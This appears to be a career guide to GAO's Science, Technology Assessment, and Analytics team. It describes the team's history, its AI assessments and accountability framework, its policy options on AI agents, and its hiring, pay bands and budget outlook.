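# GAO's Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team as a career route into AI policy

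## What the team is and how it serves Congress

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is a legislative branch agency that does audits and research for the United States Congress. Its staff examine how executive departments spend public money and run their programs. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term. The President appoints the Comptroller General with the Senate's consent, and only Congress can remove them (GAO, 2019). The post is currently vacant, and Orice Williams Brown is Acting Comptroller General.

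The Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA) team is one of GAO's 15 mission teams, each of which covers its own subject, such as health care or defense. STAA's scientists, engineers and policy analysts explain new technologies to Congress and audit federal research programs. AI is only part of its work. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) listed 44 technology assessments that GAO had finished or begun since 2019, and eight have AI in the title. The others cover topics ranging from fusion energy to cloud seeding.

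GAO publishes what its auditors find, makes recommendations, and checks whether anyone acts on them, but it cannot order an agency to do anything. For example, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on the Defense Department's rules for responsible use of AI, called on the department's chief digital and AI officer to define roles in the forum where officials discuss such issues, and to address the need for trained staff. It also asked Congress to consider directing the department to carry out older GAO recommendations on AI. If a department does not act, GAO can do little more than appeal to Congress, which controls the department's budget. Still, agencies and Congress typically implement more than 70 percent of GAO's recommendations, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan*.

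### Where the work comes from

GAO calls a single project an engagement, and nearly every engagement starts in Congress. Some start with a mandate, which is a provision in a law or in the report accompanying a bill that requires GAO to study something. The Defense Department audit began with a passage in a 2024 Senate report on the annual defense bill, and Congress waited about two years for the result. Other engagements start with a request from the leaders of a committee. Brown told Senate appropriators in April 2026 that mandates and requests consistently take 95 percent or more of GAO's resources, and that mandates make up about half of the ongoing work. Mandates have the highest priority. The remainder, 4 percent in fiscal 2025 by GAO's count, goes to work the Comptroller General starts without being asked.

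The biggest adjustment for someone who comes from research is probably that a STAA analyst can pursue a question only if a committee wants the answer, however neglected or interesting the question is. Staff do have some say in the wording of the question. In *The Return of Science and Technology Assessment for Congress* (Issues in Science and Technology), Timothy Persons, then GAO's chief scientist, described how his team discussed the scope of an assessment of machine learning in drug development with the congressional requesters before starting it. The requesters wanted to know how drug developers use AI and what that might mean for policy. GAO's executives also meet committee staff regularly to learn their plans, and an expert's idea for a study can in principle reach a committee that way.

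Members of Congress can also request quicker, less formal help, which GAO calls technical assistance. It consists of briefings, data analysis, white papers and comments on draft bills. GAO as a whole provided this help more than 640 times in fiscal 2025, about a third of them on appropriations law. STAA alone gave over 90 technical consultations in 2024, according to *Science and Technology* (2025), an entry in the project database of EPTA, a European network of parliamentary technology-assessment offices. Much of this work is confidential, so an analyst who helps fix a clause in a bill may have no public record of it. STAA also teaches congressional staff, more than 500 of whom had registered for four of its seminars on AI policy, according to GAO (2022).

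### From the Office of Technology Assessment to STAA

Congress once had a separate agency for this, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which operated from 1974 to 1995 and produced about 750 studies on subjects ranging from acid rain to polygraphs. A board of twelve members of Congress, six from each party, governed it. After the 1994 elections gave Republicans control of both houses, Congress stopped funding it. Republican critics thought the office was wasteful and hostile to their party, and that it duplicated others' work. Representative Amo Houghton, also a Republican, protested that Congress was cutting off its own supply of unbiased knowledge about science.

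GAO gradually took over part of the job. In 2002 Congress asked it to try out technology assessments, and the first covered biometrics for border security. The appropriations act for fiscal 2008 let GAO spend up to $2.5 million on such studies, and Congress made the program permanent. Before 2019 the group responsible issued only one to three major assessments a year, while also supporting other GAO reports.

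In the conference report on the fiscal 2019 legislative branch spending bill, House and Senate negotiators encouraged GAO to create a new, more prominent office for science and technology. GAO created STAA in January 2019, largely by moving existing staff. The scientists and engineers came from its Applied Research and Methods team, and the auditors of science programs came from Natural Resources and Environment.

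Accounts of the team's starting size differ. *What to expect from GAO's new science and tech team* (2019), a blog post published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation the week after the announcement, reported 70 staff at launch and plans to double that within a few years. GAO's plan from April 2019 counted 49 full-time equivalents in the functions it was merging. GAO aimed to reach 70 that fiscal year and thought it might eventually need 100 to 140.

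Not everyone thought GAO was the right place for this work. The House's new Democratic leaders wanted to revive OTA, and the Foundation for American Innovation expected supporters of OTA and STAA to compete for funding. It thought a revived OTA would have a political problem, while STAA had an institutional one: GAO's technology staff had struggled for years with thin resources and poor support from the bureaucracy, and critics found GAO's studies less thorough than OTA's. Later in 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, in a review ordered by Congress, recommended building up the existing agencies, and GAO has quoted that recommendation. STAA's output since then somewhat weakens the complaint about resources, but it doesn't show whether the studies are thorough. By March 2025 the team had published 32 technology assessments, or about five a year, and 53 two-page explainers.

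### The four functions

GAO set up STAA with four groups, and the team's careers page, *Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA)*, still describes the same four functions. Jobs at STAA differ significantly from group to group.

The Technology Assessment and Technical Assistance group, staffed by scientists and engineers, is the closest successor to OTA. Its main product, the technology assessment, explains how a technology works, what it could do for people and what could go wrong. Since 2019, most assessments have also included policy options, with the benefits and drawbacks of each. GAO added these after congressional staff and others asked for more than a discussion of implications, but it does not endorse any of them. One option in *AI and Cybersecurity*, a November 2026 assessment, is to expand the environments where defenders can test AI tools. The team also writes two-page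 Science & Tech Spotlights and, more recently, trend papers on technologies that are further off. The second trend paper, from April 2026, covered neural implants, general-purpose robots and orbital debris removal.

The Science and Technology Program Oversight group does performance audits, GAO's traditional work. Its policy analysts examine whether an agency manages its research money, patents or laboratories well, and they usually make recommendations. Past subjects include foreign influence on federally funded research, the semiconductor shortage and federal use of facial recognition. Between 2019 and July 2022, STAA issued 28 audit reports with 147 recommendations, of which agencies had by then implemented 36. That is about a quarter, far below the 70 percent that GAO gives for the whole agency, but the oldest recommendations were barely three years old and agencies take time to implement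 them. STAA averaged about eight audits a year over this period, no more than the same analysts had produced before it existed, so the early growth in output was mainly in assessments and explainers.

Engineering Sciences is the group that people interested in AI policy are least likely to know. Its operations research analysts write GAO's guides to good practice in estimating costs, planning schedules and judging whether a technology is mature enough to build into a larger system. They then apply the guides to programs, mostly for other GAO teams. They have worked on the Navy's $128 billion Columbia-class submarine program and the $15 billion modernization of the F-35 fighter. GAO's auditors used the cost guide to find that the Missile Defense Agency was leaving the military services' operating and upkeep costs out of its lifetime estimates. The White House budget office based its cost-estimating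 guidance for large federal purchases on one of GAO's guides.

The Innovation Lab's data scientists build tools for auditors and test new technology before the rest of GAO relies on it. One of the Lab's programs tracks what Congress is doing and links it to relevant GAO reports, and another helps staff draft in GAO's house style. For other agencies, the Lab helped build a simulator in which officials design an imaginary benefits program, choose its identity checks, and see how their choices affect payments to fake applicants. It also worked on GAO's 2021 AI Accountability Framework, a set of practices for agencies that use AI. The Lab is the better fit for a machine-learning engineer who wants to keep writing code, while one who would rather explain the technology to lawmakers would fit better in the assessment group.

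### Size and leadership

STAA grew quickly at first, to 98 people in fiscal 2020 and 129 by July 2022, and GAO then projected 165 for fiscal 2023. The team may not have that many now, since the projection is more than three years old and GAO as a whole has been shrinking. The 2022 count includes auditors, cost analysts and software people whose work OTA never did, so it isn't directly comparable to the 143 full-time staff that OTA was allowed in its last year, even though readers sometimes take STAA for a revival of OTA.

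John Neumann is the team's managing director, according to GAO's July 2026 organization chart (GAO 2026). In 2019 he shared the job with Persons, who was also chief scientist. GAO has since separated the two roles. The chart lists the current chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, alongside the chief economist and the chief actuary. In Federal News Network's *Meet the new chief scientist at the government's premier oversight agency*, Thomas said his predecessor had concentrated on STAA and his own role was broader.

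The Lab's position is less clear. The July 2026 chart lists it separately, with Andrew Kurtzman as director, but STAA's web page still presents it as part of the team's work. AGA's conference biography, *Andrew Kurtzman*, describes projects for all of GAO and advice to other legislative branch offices. Applicants for a Lab post may want to ask who would supervise them.

The Polaris Council, a group of outside science-policy experts, meets regularly to advise STAA on the issues it should be watching.

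### Who else works on AI for Congress

Inside GAO, the team that people most easily confuse with STAA is Information Technology and Cybersecurity (ITC), under Nick Marinos. It is much older. GAO has had a team for information technology for more than 40 years, as GAO (2025) noted in an update on its science work. It was also much larger when STAA began: in 2019 GAO planned to bring ITC to about 175 people. Its auditors examine whether agencies such as the Internal Revenue Service protect their systems, sometimes by probing network defenses in detail, and they review big software projects and the protection of power grids and pipelines. AI reaches them through security and privacy, for instance when new technology changes what an agency can do with personal data. Many ITC staff hold professional security certificates. (GAO's own computers are the business of yet another office, under the chief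 information officer, and an "IT" vacancy at GAO may well be there.)

GAO's other mission teams also audit AI when it comes up in their subjects, as it now often does in defense and health care, and STAA lends them specialists. One of STAA's leaders wrote in The Hill that an audit of how the Defense Department was reorganizing to incorporate AI had relied on key contributions from the team. A report's title is therefore a poor guide to who did the work. The November 2026 assessment of AI and cybersecurity, for example, has a subject that sounds like ITC's but a format that is STAA's specialty. GAO reports normally end with a list of contacts and contributing staff, which a job seeker who admires a particular report can check before deciding where to apply.

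AI work is likely to increase across several GAO teams. Will (2026) reported in *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* that GAO's strategic plan for 2027 to 2032 has a goal of assessing how the government uses and oversees AI, including whether its policies and regulations work. The plan separately mentions technology assessments and the national-security risks of AI.

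The Congressional Research Service is a separate employer from GAO and is part of the Library of Congress. Its analysts and lawyers answer questions from any member or committee, often within days, through background reports and confidential memos. They do not audit agencies or make recommendations. A congressional aide who needs to understand existing law on AI and copyright by Friday would call the Research Service. If the aide's committee wants to know whether the Defense Department follows its own AI rules, it would ask GAO, because answering that question requires going into the department to interview officials and read the files.

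## How the team studies AI

GAO has published both a technology assessment and a performance audit about AI in cybersecurity, which illustrate how the two kinds of product differ. The assessment, *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026), explains how attackers and defenders use AI and offers 16 policy options to "policymakers". GAO uses that word for legislatures, agencies, standards organizations and companies, so no specific person or organization has to respond. For the audit, published in February 2024, GAO examined how the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) managed its own AI tools for cybersecurity. GAO made eight recommendations, each addressed to a specific official. One is for the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of DHS, to document where the data behind a certain tool came from. DHS agreed with all eight, but GAO still listed them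 all as open in February 2026.

GAO lists benefits, drawbacks, and examples of how to carry out each policy option. *Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects*, an April 2025 assessment, includes the option of improving data collection, for instance by having developers publish how much energy and water their models use. GAO notes that this would help policymakers identify which environmental effects to address, but that companies may consider the figures proprietary and that it could be hard to separate generative AI's share from that of other computing. Taking no new action is also an option, with its own benefits and drawbacks. Even an analyst who becomes convinced that Congress should require disclosure can only set out the considerations.

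A Science & Tech Spotlight has room only to explain a subject, name the main opportunities and challenges, and raise questions for lawmakers. GAO has published one on deepfakes. A framework is a set of good practices, with questions for auditors to ask about each.

GAO uses these labels loosely. It classifies its first two reports on generative AI as technology assessments, but both are short question-and-answer papers without policy options. GAO's AI Accountability Framework also appears in other products. Auditors used it to evaluate DHS, and the April 2025 assessment lists wider use of it as a policy option.

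### The AI Accountability Framework

By 2021 governments had written many principles for AI, but auditors had little guidance on how to check whether anyone followed them. The US Defense Department had five principles, and 46 countries had adopted a set from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. In September 2020 the Comptroller General held a two-day forum on the problem with experts from government, industry, universities and nonprofits. GAO staff also reviewed the literature and interviewed auditors, program managers, developers, privacy experts and civil liberties advocates. They counted something as a key practice if at least two independent sources described it as important. Forum participants, including officials from three agencies and two inspectors general's offices, reviewed the resulting framework before GAO published it in June 2021.

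It has 31 practices under four principles:

- **Governance:** the agency sets clear goals, assigns responsibilities, hires people with the right skills and manages risks.
- **Data:** the data are of high quality, reliable and representative.
- **Performance:** the system produces results that fit the program's objectives.
- **Monitoring:** the system stays reliable and relevant as conditions change.

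One practice under the data principle is to assess the reliability of the data used to develop a model. The auditor asks, among other things, how accurate, complete and valid the data are, and how well they represent the people the system serves. The auditor collects the agency's own reliability assessments, records of where the data came from, and samples of the training data. The auditor then analyzes the samples statistically to verify the agency's assessment, and interviews people ranging from data managers to social scientists.

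In the DHS audit, GAO applied this practice to Automated PII Detection, a tool DHS uses to prevent unnecessary sharing of personal information. It chose 11 practices in all to suit the tool and an early stage of AI adoption. DHS had fully implemented four and partly implemented five. Officials said they had done nothing on the remaining two, which were documenting the sources of the tool's data and assessing the data's reliability. GAO recommended that DHS do both.

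The auditors also checked the public inventory in which DHS lists its uses of AI. Candice Wright, a director at STAA, told Federal News Network that the inventory had 21 entries, two of them related to cybersecurity. Officials told GAO that one of those two was not AI. DHS reviewed entries before adding them but did not confirm that they were AI.

A machine-learning engineer may find such an audit less technical than the framework suggests. The framework includes procedures for running test cases through a model and measuring its precision and recall, but GAO's summary of the DHS audit mentions only documents and interviews. DHS officials said they had never assessed their data, so the auditors had no assessment to test.

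GAO has promoted the framework elsewhere too. A GAO employee told the National Institute of Standards and Technology about it in an email, *Recent GAO AI Accountability Framework* (Mayo, 2021), while the institute was preparing its own framework for AI risk. FedScoop reported that GAO pointed to the framework as a useful guide when it reviewed how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used AI to select tax returns for audit. GAO has also suggested it to the Department of Veterans Affairs in testimony. These examples show GAO promoting its own work and are weak evidence that agencies have adopted the framework.

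The framework is also becoming dated, because GAO wrote it for the machine-learning systems of 2021. Several practices rely on an agency being able to examine the training data, which it usually can't do when it buys access to a commercial language model. None of the 31 practices deals specifically with AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, although one covers human supervision.

GAO acknowledged part of the problem in the April 2025 assessment, warning that available frameworks "may not sufficiently address" the human effects of new developments in generative AI, and that reviews based on them may be insufficient, costly and slow. Experts GAO consulted for *AI and Cybersecurity* named outdated frameworks, though not GAO's in particular, as an obstacle for people defending computer systems.

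### From research question to published assessment

*AI and Cybersecurity* addresses four questions: how AI has improved attackers' capabilities, how defenders use it and what they gain, what difficulties they face, and which policy options might help. EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity Technology Assessment*, the project's entry in the European network's database, lists nearly the same four, so GAO seems to have kept the scope once it had settled it.

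The analysts' basic work was reading literature and agency documents, which they did for all four questions. Analysts did similar reading for GAO's first report on generative AI, searching several databases for government reports, conference papers and peer-reviewed articles from 2022 to 2024. They used what they found to settle on terminology, explain how the models work, and choose which industries to discuss.

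The cybersecurity team also interviewed people from agencies, universities and companies, and held a multi-day meeting of outside experts. STAA relies heavily on such experts, and drew on 280 of them for 19 assessments between 2019 and July 2022, or about 15 each. Much of the material on defenders' difficulties in *AI and Cybersecurity* comes from experts, several of whom named fragmented regulation and poor data sharing as key challenges. The job is therefore closer to writing a careful review article than to running experiments, and an analyst needs to be good at questioning specialists and noticing where they disagree.

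For the question about policy, the team first looked for goals that the government already had. It searched executive orders, national strategies, federal laws and GAO's High Risk List, which covers federal programs with serious problems. It settled on four goals and sorted the options under them:

| Policy goal | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Close gaps in cybersecurity guidance and practice | 4 | Harmonize cybersecurity requirements |
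| Fill gaps in research | 3 | Expand AI testing environments |
| Govern AI tools throughout their use | 7 | Require human authorization for consequential actions |
| Strengthen the cybersecurity workforce | 2 | Keep up workers' skills in current practices |

Some options respond directly to the team's findings. For example, the team found no widely accepted way to evaluate how good generative AI is at attack or defense, and more testing environments could help.

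GAO has its drafts reviewed before publication. It sent a draft of *Generative AI Training, Development, and Deployment Considerations*, its October 2024 report on AI companies, to selected experts and revised it in response to their technical comments. An audited agency can also state whether it agrees with each recommendation. The IRS, for example, agreed with all eight recommendations in a March 2026 audit of its use of AI and described what it planned to do about each. GAO also incorporated the agency's technical comments. GAO's internal quality rules require staff to gather enough suitable evidence for their stated objectives and to discuss the limitations of their work.

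GAO acknowledged 14 staff members in the 13-page October 2024 report: two assistant directors, an analyst-in-charge and 11 others. Newcomers should expect colleagues to question and rewrite their drafts.

Someone who joins STAA to work on AI will probably work regularly with ITC, GAO's information technology team. The three named contacts for *AI and Cybersecurity* include Karen Howard, who has directed technology assessment at STAA, and Kevin Walsh, a director in ITC. EPTA's entry lists STAA as project leader, but ITC clearly took part. Walsh is also a contact, alongside a STAA director, for the DHS audit and for all three of GAO's generative AI assessments.

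### Generative AI and what the companies would not disclose

In 2023, Senators Gary Peters and Edward Markey asked GAO for a detailed assessment of generative AI's potential harms and how to reduce them, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2025). EPTA's *Generative AI Technology Assessment* describes GAO's plan for a series of technology assessments and a federal audit. To examine federal use, GAO studied 12 agencies that had reported using generative AI.

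The series began in June 2024 with *Generative AI Technologies and Their Commercial Applications*, a primer for readers who may be new to AI. Its main finding is that generative AI differs from earlier AI in its ability to create new content, the amount of training data it needs, and the size and complexity of its models. It also describes uses in fields such as health care and education. GAO took these from the literature and did not independently confirm that the models could do what the literature described.

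The October 2024 report describes how companies build their models. GAO interviewed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI, all of which had made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 to manage AI's risks. It found that developers commonly use benchmark tests, safety and privacy policies, mixed teams of specialists, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. GAO did not evaluate whether these practices work. The developers acknowledged that their models could still produce false or biased answers and were open to attack.

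The companies would not give detailed information about their training data. Many said only that it included material publicly available on the internet. They did not disclose how much of it was copyrighted, or how they selected and filtered it to comply with their own privacy and safety policies. GAO concluded that "we cannot evaluate the efficacy of those processes." One expert told GAO that openness about training data had declined over time.

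GAO met a similar obstacle in the April 2025 assessment. Its main environmental finding was that generative AI uses significant energy and water, but companies generally don't report the details. GAO could cite an International Energy Agency estimate that data centers used about 4 percent of US electricity in 2022 and might use 6 percent in 2026, but it couldn't establish how much of that was due to generative AI. GAO also identified five risks and challenges for people, but said it was difficult to be definitive about them because the technology was changing quickly and developers kept key technical information private.

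In the DHS audit, officials told GAO about failures in their own work, but for the generative AI series, GAO depended on what companies chose to publish or say in interviews. That is a serious limit for anyone who hopes to examine frontier AI from inside GAO. A STAA analyst can document that information is missing, which is useful to Congress, but may have no better view of a company's models than an outside researcher.

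### Severe risks

This work contains little about humans losing control of advanced AI. The October 2024 report mentions that several companies do tests related to autonomous replication and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but it covers these tests in only a few lines and includes no results.

*AI and Cybersecurity* has more on autonomous systems, including how attackers use AI agents to carry out several stages of an attack with minimal human input. GAO's options include human authorization for consequential actions, a predictable fallback for critical security functions, and restrictions on autonomous, unpredictable AI in consequential functions until it has been certified. Another option is research on managing the identities of AI agents, which matters for knowing which agent did what. Measures like these could limit the damage from an agent that pursued the wrong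 goal. But GAO proposed them for cybersecurity tools, and none of the project's four questions was about whether an advanced system might escape its developers' control.

GAO also reported in November 2026 that covert testers had used common AI platforms to create viable attack plans. GAO has paid much more attention to misuse, reliability and poor management than to loss of control. That would probably change only if congressional committees began asking about loss of control.

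### Whether the work is too slow

An AI project at GAO can take from a few months to a year and a half. The accountability framework took 16 months. The first generative AI report took about a year, and the October 2024 report took about four months, though it drew on research GAO began in 2023. The April 2025 assessment took 17 months, by the dates in GAO's project entry, and reached Markey nearly two years after his request. EPTA gives May 2026 as the start of the cybersecurity assessment, which would make it a six-month project, but that date may only be when GAO listed it.

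A lot can change in that time. In June 2024 GAO wrote that generative AI had over 100 million users worldwide. Four months later it quoted one developer saying that a single model had more than 200 million users a week. The June report also has a table of what various companies' models could do as of April 2024, two months before publication. A congressional aide who looked up the table today would learn little about current models.

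GAO says it has faster products for urgent questions. Its 2022 account of the team said that it matches the product to the size of the issue and to how quickly Congress needs the information, and it offers "just-in-time" technical consultations as well as formal reports. It can also publish in installments, so that Congress gets some findings sooner. The EPTA entry for the first generative AI project lists three questions, about the technology, companies' practices and training data. GAO answered the first in June 2024 and left the other two for October. Long reports can also cover recent events. *AI and Cybersecurity* came out on November 20, 2026, and describes an attack from that June.

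This only partly answers the objection. Outsiders can't check or learn from a confidential consultation, and a two-page Spotlight can't replace a study with dozens of sources. Long reports probably work best on matters that change more slowly than the models do, such as whether agencies keep proper records and what companies are willing to disclose. For example, the October 2024 finding on training data held up: six months later, GAO was still reporting that companies "often provide limited information" about that data, in a passage quoted by MeriTalk.

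## Jobs, hiring and pay

GAO says STAA employs physical, biological and data scientists, systems and aerospace engineers, policy and operations research analysts, and software developers. Rank affects daily work at least as much as job title. GAO ranks its analysts and scientists in pay bands, which are broader than the 15 grades of the General Schedule, the pay scale at most federal agencies. Entry-level staff start in Band I and can move up to Bands IIA, IIB and III.

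### What staff do at each band

Band I staff support engagements that other people lead. In the early 2020s GAO advertised a Band I computer-science post at STAA on USAJOBS, the federal government's job site, and named AI and machine learning among the topics. The new hire would do background research, write interview questions, take notes, analyze the answers and help draft the report. The job also included "indexing and referencing", which at GAO means tying each statement in a draft to its evidence and checking the match. The new hire would advise colleagues on computer systems and cybersecurity risks, but the listed duties didn't include building or training models.

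Band IIA is still mostly a supporting role. GAO's *Sr. Biological Scientist / General Engineer / Physical Scientist*, a 2025 notice for promoting existing staff, lists nearly the same duties as those at Band I. An outside hire at this level may get more responsibility. In 2019 GAO wanted a Band IIA nuclear specialist who would "support or lead" assessments and audits, advise teams across the agency and draft policy options.

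GAO's *Sr. General Engineer / Biological Scientist / Physical Scientist*, another 2025 promotion notice, gives Band IIB staff primary responsibility for designing and scoping an engagement. They estimate how many people it needs, set the schedule, develop the key findings and oversee the staff assigned to them. Formal supervision probably starts above Band IIB, since GAO has labeled at least one STAA post at that level non-supervisory.

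Under GAO's 2025 promotion notices, a Band I scientist or engineer needed two years at the agency to reach Band IIA, or 18 months if they had arrived with a year of directly related experience. Reaching IIB took at least another year, so someone who joins at Band I can't expect to design their own study for at least two and a half years. GAO offered only four promotions to IIA and two to IIB in those notices.

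### Where a machine-learning background fits

The Band I computer-science post is the most accessible for someone without policy or audit experience. GAO asked for one year of experience analyzing data, presenting results in writing and in person, and doing laboratory or literature research. It gave dissertations as an example of the writing, so a recent graduate with a research degree could plausibly qualify. For a similar physical-science post, GAO listed experience with the policy implications of technology as desirable but not required.

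More senior posts require more experience. For the 2019 nuclear post, GAO wanted practical experience in carrying out, evaluating or auditing scientific programs. A research manager might meet that requirement without having been an auditor, but an engineer who had only written code probably wouldn't.

The Innovation Lab has the most hands-on work. GAO's *Interdisciplinary Computer Engineer/Computer Scientist (Emerging Technologies)* (2020) advertised a Band IIB post taking prototypes, including machine-learning systems, from idea to deployment. Applicants also needed professional knowledge of government auditing or accounting standards, which few engineers at technology companies have. Other Lab jobs have little to do with machine learning. In mid-2026 GAO sought a cloud specialist to run the Lab's Amazon servers, control costs and oversee contractors. The job required no degree, but only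 permanent GAO employees could apply.

GAO has also hired Science and Technology Fellows for one-year posts that it can extend to three years. In its advertisement for the fellowship, GAO (2024) listed AI first among the areas of expertise it wanted and offered $100,747 to $191,900 a year. Fellows join at Band IIA or IIB and work on assessments and audits, but they cannot convert to permanent staff. The fellowship was open to biologists, engineers and physical scientists, and a computer-science degree alone did not qualify. A computer scientist could still qualify under the engineering rules, for example with at least a year of professional engineering experience under an engineer's supervision.

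Policy analysts in the oversight group and operations research analysts in Engineering Sciences would use machine-learning skills less directly, but a technical degree is still useful in both roles. In a 2019 recruitment sheet, GAO required a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics for permanent posts in all four STAA groups.

### Who can apply

Applicants must be US citizens, according to GAO's *How to Apply*. GAO's jobs are in the excepted service, which means they are outside the federal government's standard competitive hiring system.

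Degree requirements depend on the official job category, so applicants may want to check their transcripts against them before applying. For the computer-science post, GAO accepted a bachelor's degree in computer science, or any bachelor's degree with 30 semester hours of mathematics, statistics and computer science. At least 15 of those hours had to be in mathematics and statistics, including calculus. A mathematics graduate can qualify as a physical scientist only with 24 semester hours of physical science or related engineering.

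New Band I analysts spend two years in the Professional Development Program, a probationary period that combines classroom training, coaching and work on different projects. GAO assigns projects based on its own needs as well as the analyst's background, so someone who joins to work on AI may spend part of the two years on other subjects.

GAO investigates new hires' backgrounds, and some projects require a security clearance. Band I scientists must also file a financial disclosure statement, which the government uses to identify conflicts of interest. Anyone with shares or unvested equity in an AI company should ask how GAO would treat those holdings before accepting an offer. Federal law requires GAO to bar its employees from the political activities that the Hatch Act prohibits for executive-branch employees, such as running in a partisan election.

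STAA has advertised jobs in Washington, Atlanta, Boston, Dallas, Denver, Huntsville, Oakland and Seattle. GAO does not pay for relocation.

### Internships

An internship is probably the easiest way in for a student. STAA offered several for summer 2026, all full-time and lasting 10 to 16 weeks:

| Internship | Who could apply | Closing date |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation Lab, graduate | Students of mathematics, statistics, computer science, data science or a related field | February 4, 2026 |
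| Innovation Lab, undergraduate | Students in the same fields with at least 60 semester hours or an associate's degree | Not listed |
| Engineering, graduate | Engineering students | March 4, 2026, or after 50 applications |
| Biological science, graduate | Students of biology, chemistry and related fields | March 4, 2026 |

The Lab's interns help build data-science prototypes with tools such as Python and R. Interns in the engineering and biology posts do much the same research and interviewing as Band I staff. GAO's *Summer Graduate Technology Intern* offered $27.66 or $33.84 an hour in Washington, depending on how much graduate study the student had finished.

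An intern who works at least 400 hours and completes their degree may get a permanent or fixed-term job, but only if GAO has the money and needs staff. GAO's *Graduate Engineering Internship* limits applications to 50, so applying early is important. If GAO keeps the same calendar, announcements for summer 2027 should appear in January and February.

### Pay

These 2026 salary ranges took effect on January 11 (GAO, 2026). Of the eight cities where STAA has advertised, Huntsville has the lowest pay and Oakland the highest.

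| Band | Approximate General Schedule grade | Washington | Huntsville | Oakland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | GS-7 to GS-12 | $72,248–$120,200 | $65,699–$108,855 | $79,807–$133,945 |
| IIA | GS-13 | $114,722–$160,934 | $103,850–$145,744 | $127,366–$179,337 |
| IIB | GS-14 | $127,582–$197,200 | $114,906–$184,025 | $142,431–$197,200 |
| III | GS-15 | $161,667–$197,200 | $145,599–$197,200 | $180,480–$197,200 |

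GAO equated Band IIA with GS-13 in its 2019 announcement. The other grades are estimates based on the experience GAO requires and the salaries it pays. The Band I figures are for analysts; IT analysts start higher, at $79,334 in Washington.

GAO's pay bands are wider than the matching GS grades, so the starting salary within a band matters. A GS-13 employee in Washington earns about $121,800 to $158,300, based on the national rates in NIST's *2026 expert and consultant daily wages* (2026) and the 33.94 percent local supplement in OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* (2026). GAO's Band IIA starts about $7,000 lower and ends slightly higher.

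### How to apply

The process varies between jobs, but it usually goes roughly like this:

1. GAO posts the vacancy on USAJOBS, where applicants need an account. They can set up alerts for new GAO jobs, and should check who is eligible before doing anything else.
2. The applicant submits a résumé and, if the job has a degree requirement, transcripts. Since September 27, 2025, the résumé can be no longer than two pages. It still has to include the month and year each job started and ended, and the weekly hours.
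3. The applicant fills in a questionnaire about their experience. In GAO's *Interdisciplinary Data Scientist (Advanced Analytics)* (2022), one of the questions was whether they had the required year of specialized experience. Some posts also require short essays. Writing "see resume" instead of an answer can lead to rejection.
4. GAO's personnel office checks whether applicants meet the minimum requirements. It often then sorts them into "Best Qualified", "Well Qualified" and "Qualified", and normally only the first group can get an interview. For hard-to-fill jobs, GAO can use direct hiring, which skips the ranking and sends all qualified applicants to the hiring official.
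5. GAO interviews the strongest candidates, sometimes more than once, and may contact references. It may ask applicants for Lab internships to analyze some data and present the results.
6. GAO makes a tentative offer, investigates the candidate's background, agrees on a start date and makes a final offer.

The last step comes from GAO's announcement for chief scientist, which describes the hiring process in the most detail. For that post, panels of executives interviewed candidates, and salary negotiations began at the tentative offer. More junior candidates may have a simpler process, but they too should be careful about resigning from another job before the final offer.

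For direct-hire posts, applicants mainly have to show in the questionnaire and résumé that they meet the requirements. When GAO ranks applicants, they also have to show why they are better than others. In either case, it helps to describe the required experience in the announcement's own terms and give specific examples. In its 2019 recruitment sheet, GAO also advised applicants to read its past reports and become familiar with its style.

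### How long hiring takes

GAO's 45 hires for IT management jobs in fiscal 2024 took 105.4 days on average, according to *Time to Hire* (GAO OIG, 2026), an evaluation GAO's inspector general published in August. GAO's target was 98 days, or 101 when a panel of experts reviewed the applications. Executive agencies took 94.6 days on average to fill similar jobs, and their goal is 80 days. FedScoop's *IT hiring at GAO lags watchdog's own timeframes, OIG finds* (Bracken, 2026) mistakenly gives 94.6 days as the government's goal.

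These numbers are only a rough guide for STAA applicants. The inspector general looked at IT management jobs across GAO and did not calculate an average for STAA or for scientists, engineers and policy analysts. The 45 hires also included internal promotions. GAO's target covers the time from the first discussion of a vacancy to the new employee's first day, so some of it passes before anyone can apply. But GAO's records often left out part of the early planning, so the true average may be longer.

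Applicants can still reasonably expect hiring to take three to four months. GAO told the inspector general that it needs more time to hire than other agencies because of its qualification reviews, expert panels and occasional extra interviews. The inspector general warned that good candidates might take other jobs while they wait.

### The chances of an opening

This is a bad time to seek a permanent job at GAO from outside. GAO had 3,556 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2025 and planned for 3,353 in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 it asked Congress for $860 million, 5.9 percent more than the year before, but expected even the full amount to pay for only 3,210, a cut of about 4 percent. Brown explained that GAO's budget had been flat since fiscal 2024 while wages, health insurance and other costs rose.

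GAO has nearly stopped hiring at entry level. In fiscal 2025 it hired fewer than 10 entry-level employees across the agency and shrank by about 100 staff because it did not replace people who left. The inspector general attributed this to budget constraints and did not mention a formal hiring freeze, but the effect on outside applicants is much the same as a freeze.

GAO's budget for fiscal 2027 is still uncertain. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would cut GAO's funding by 25 percent. Staff costs make up more than four fifths of GAO's budget, so that cut would almost certainly mean losing many more people. *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026) reports that Senate Republicans published a draft in November with the full $860 million. Stopgap funding lasts until December 11, and Congress may extend it instead of passing a full-year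 budget. A long extension at the current level would leave GAO with less than it requested and make hiring harder.

Congress may become more favorable to GAO in January, when Democrats take control. Patty Murray, the top Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, criticized the November draft for underfunding work that supports oversight of the executive branch. GAO's next permanent leader will also influence hiring, but President Trump's nominee may not be confirmed, according to *Trump's pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress* (Heckman, 2026).

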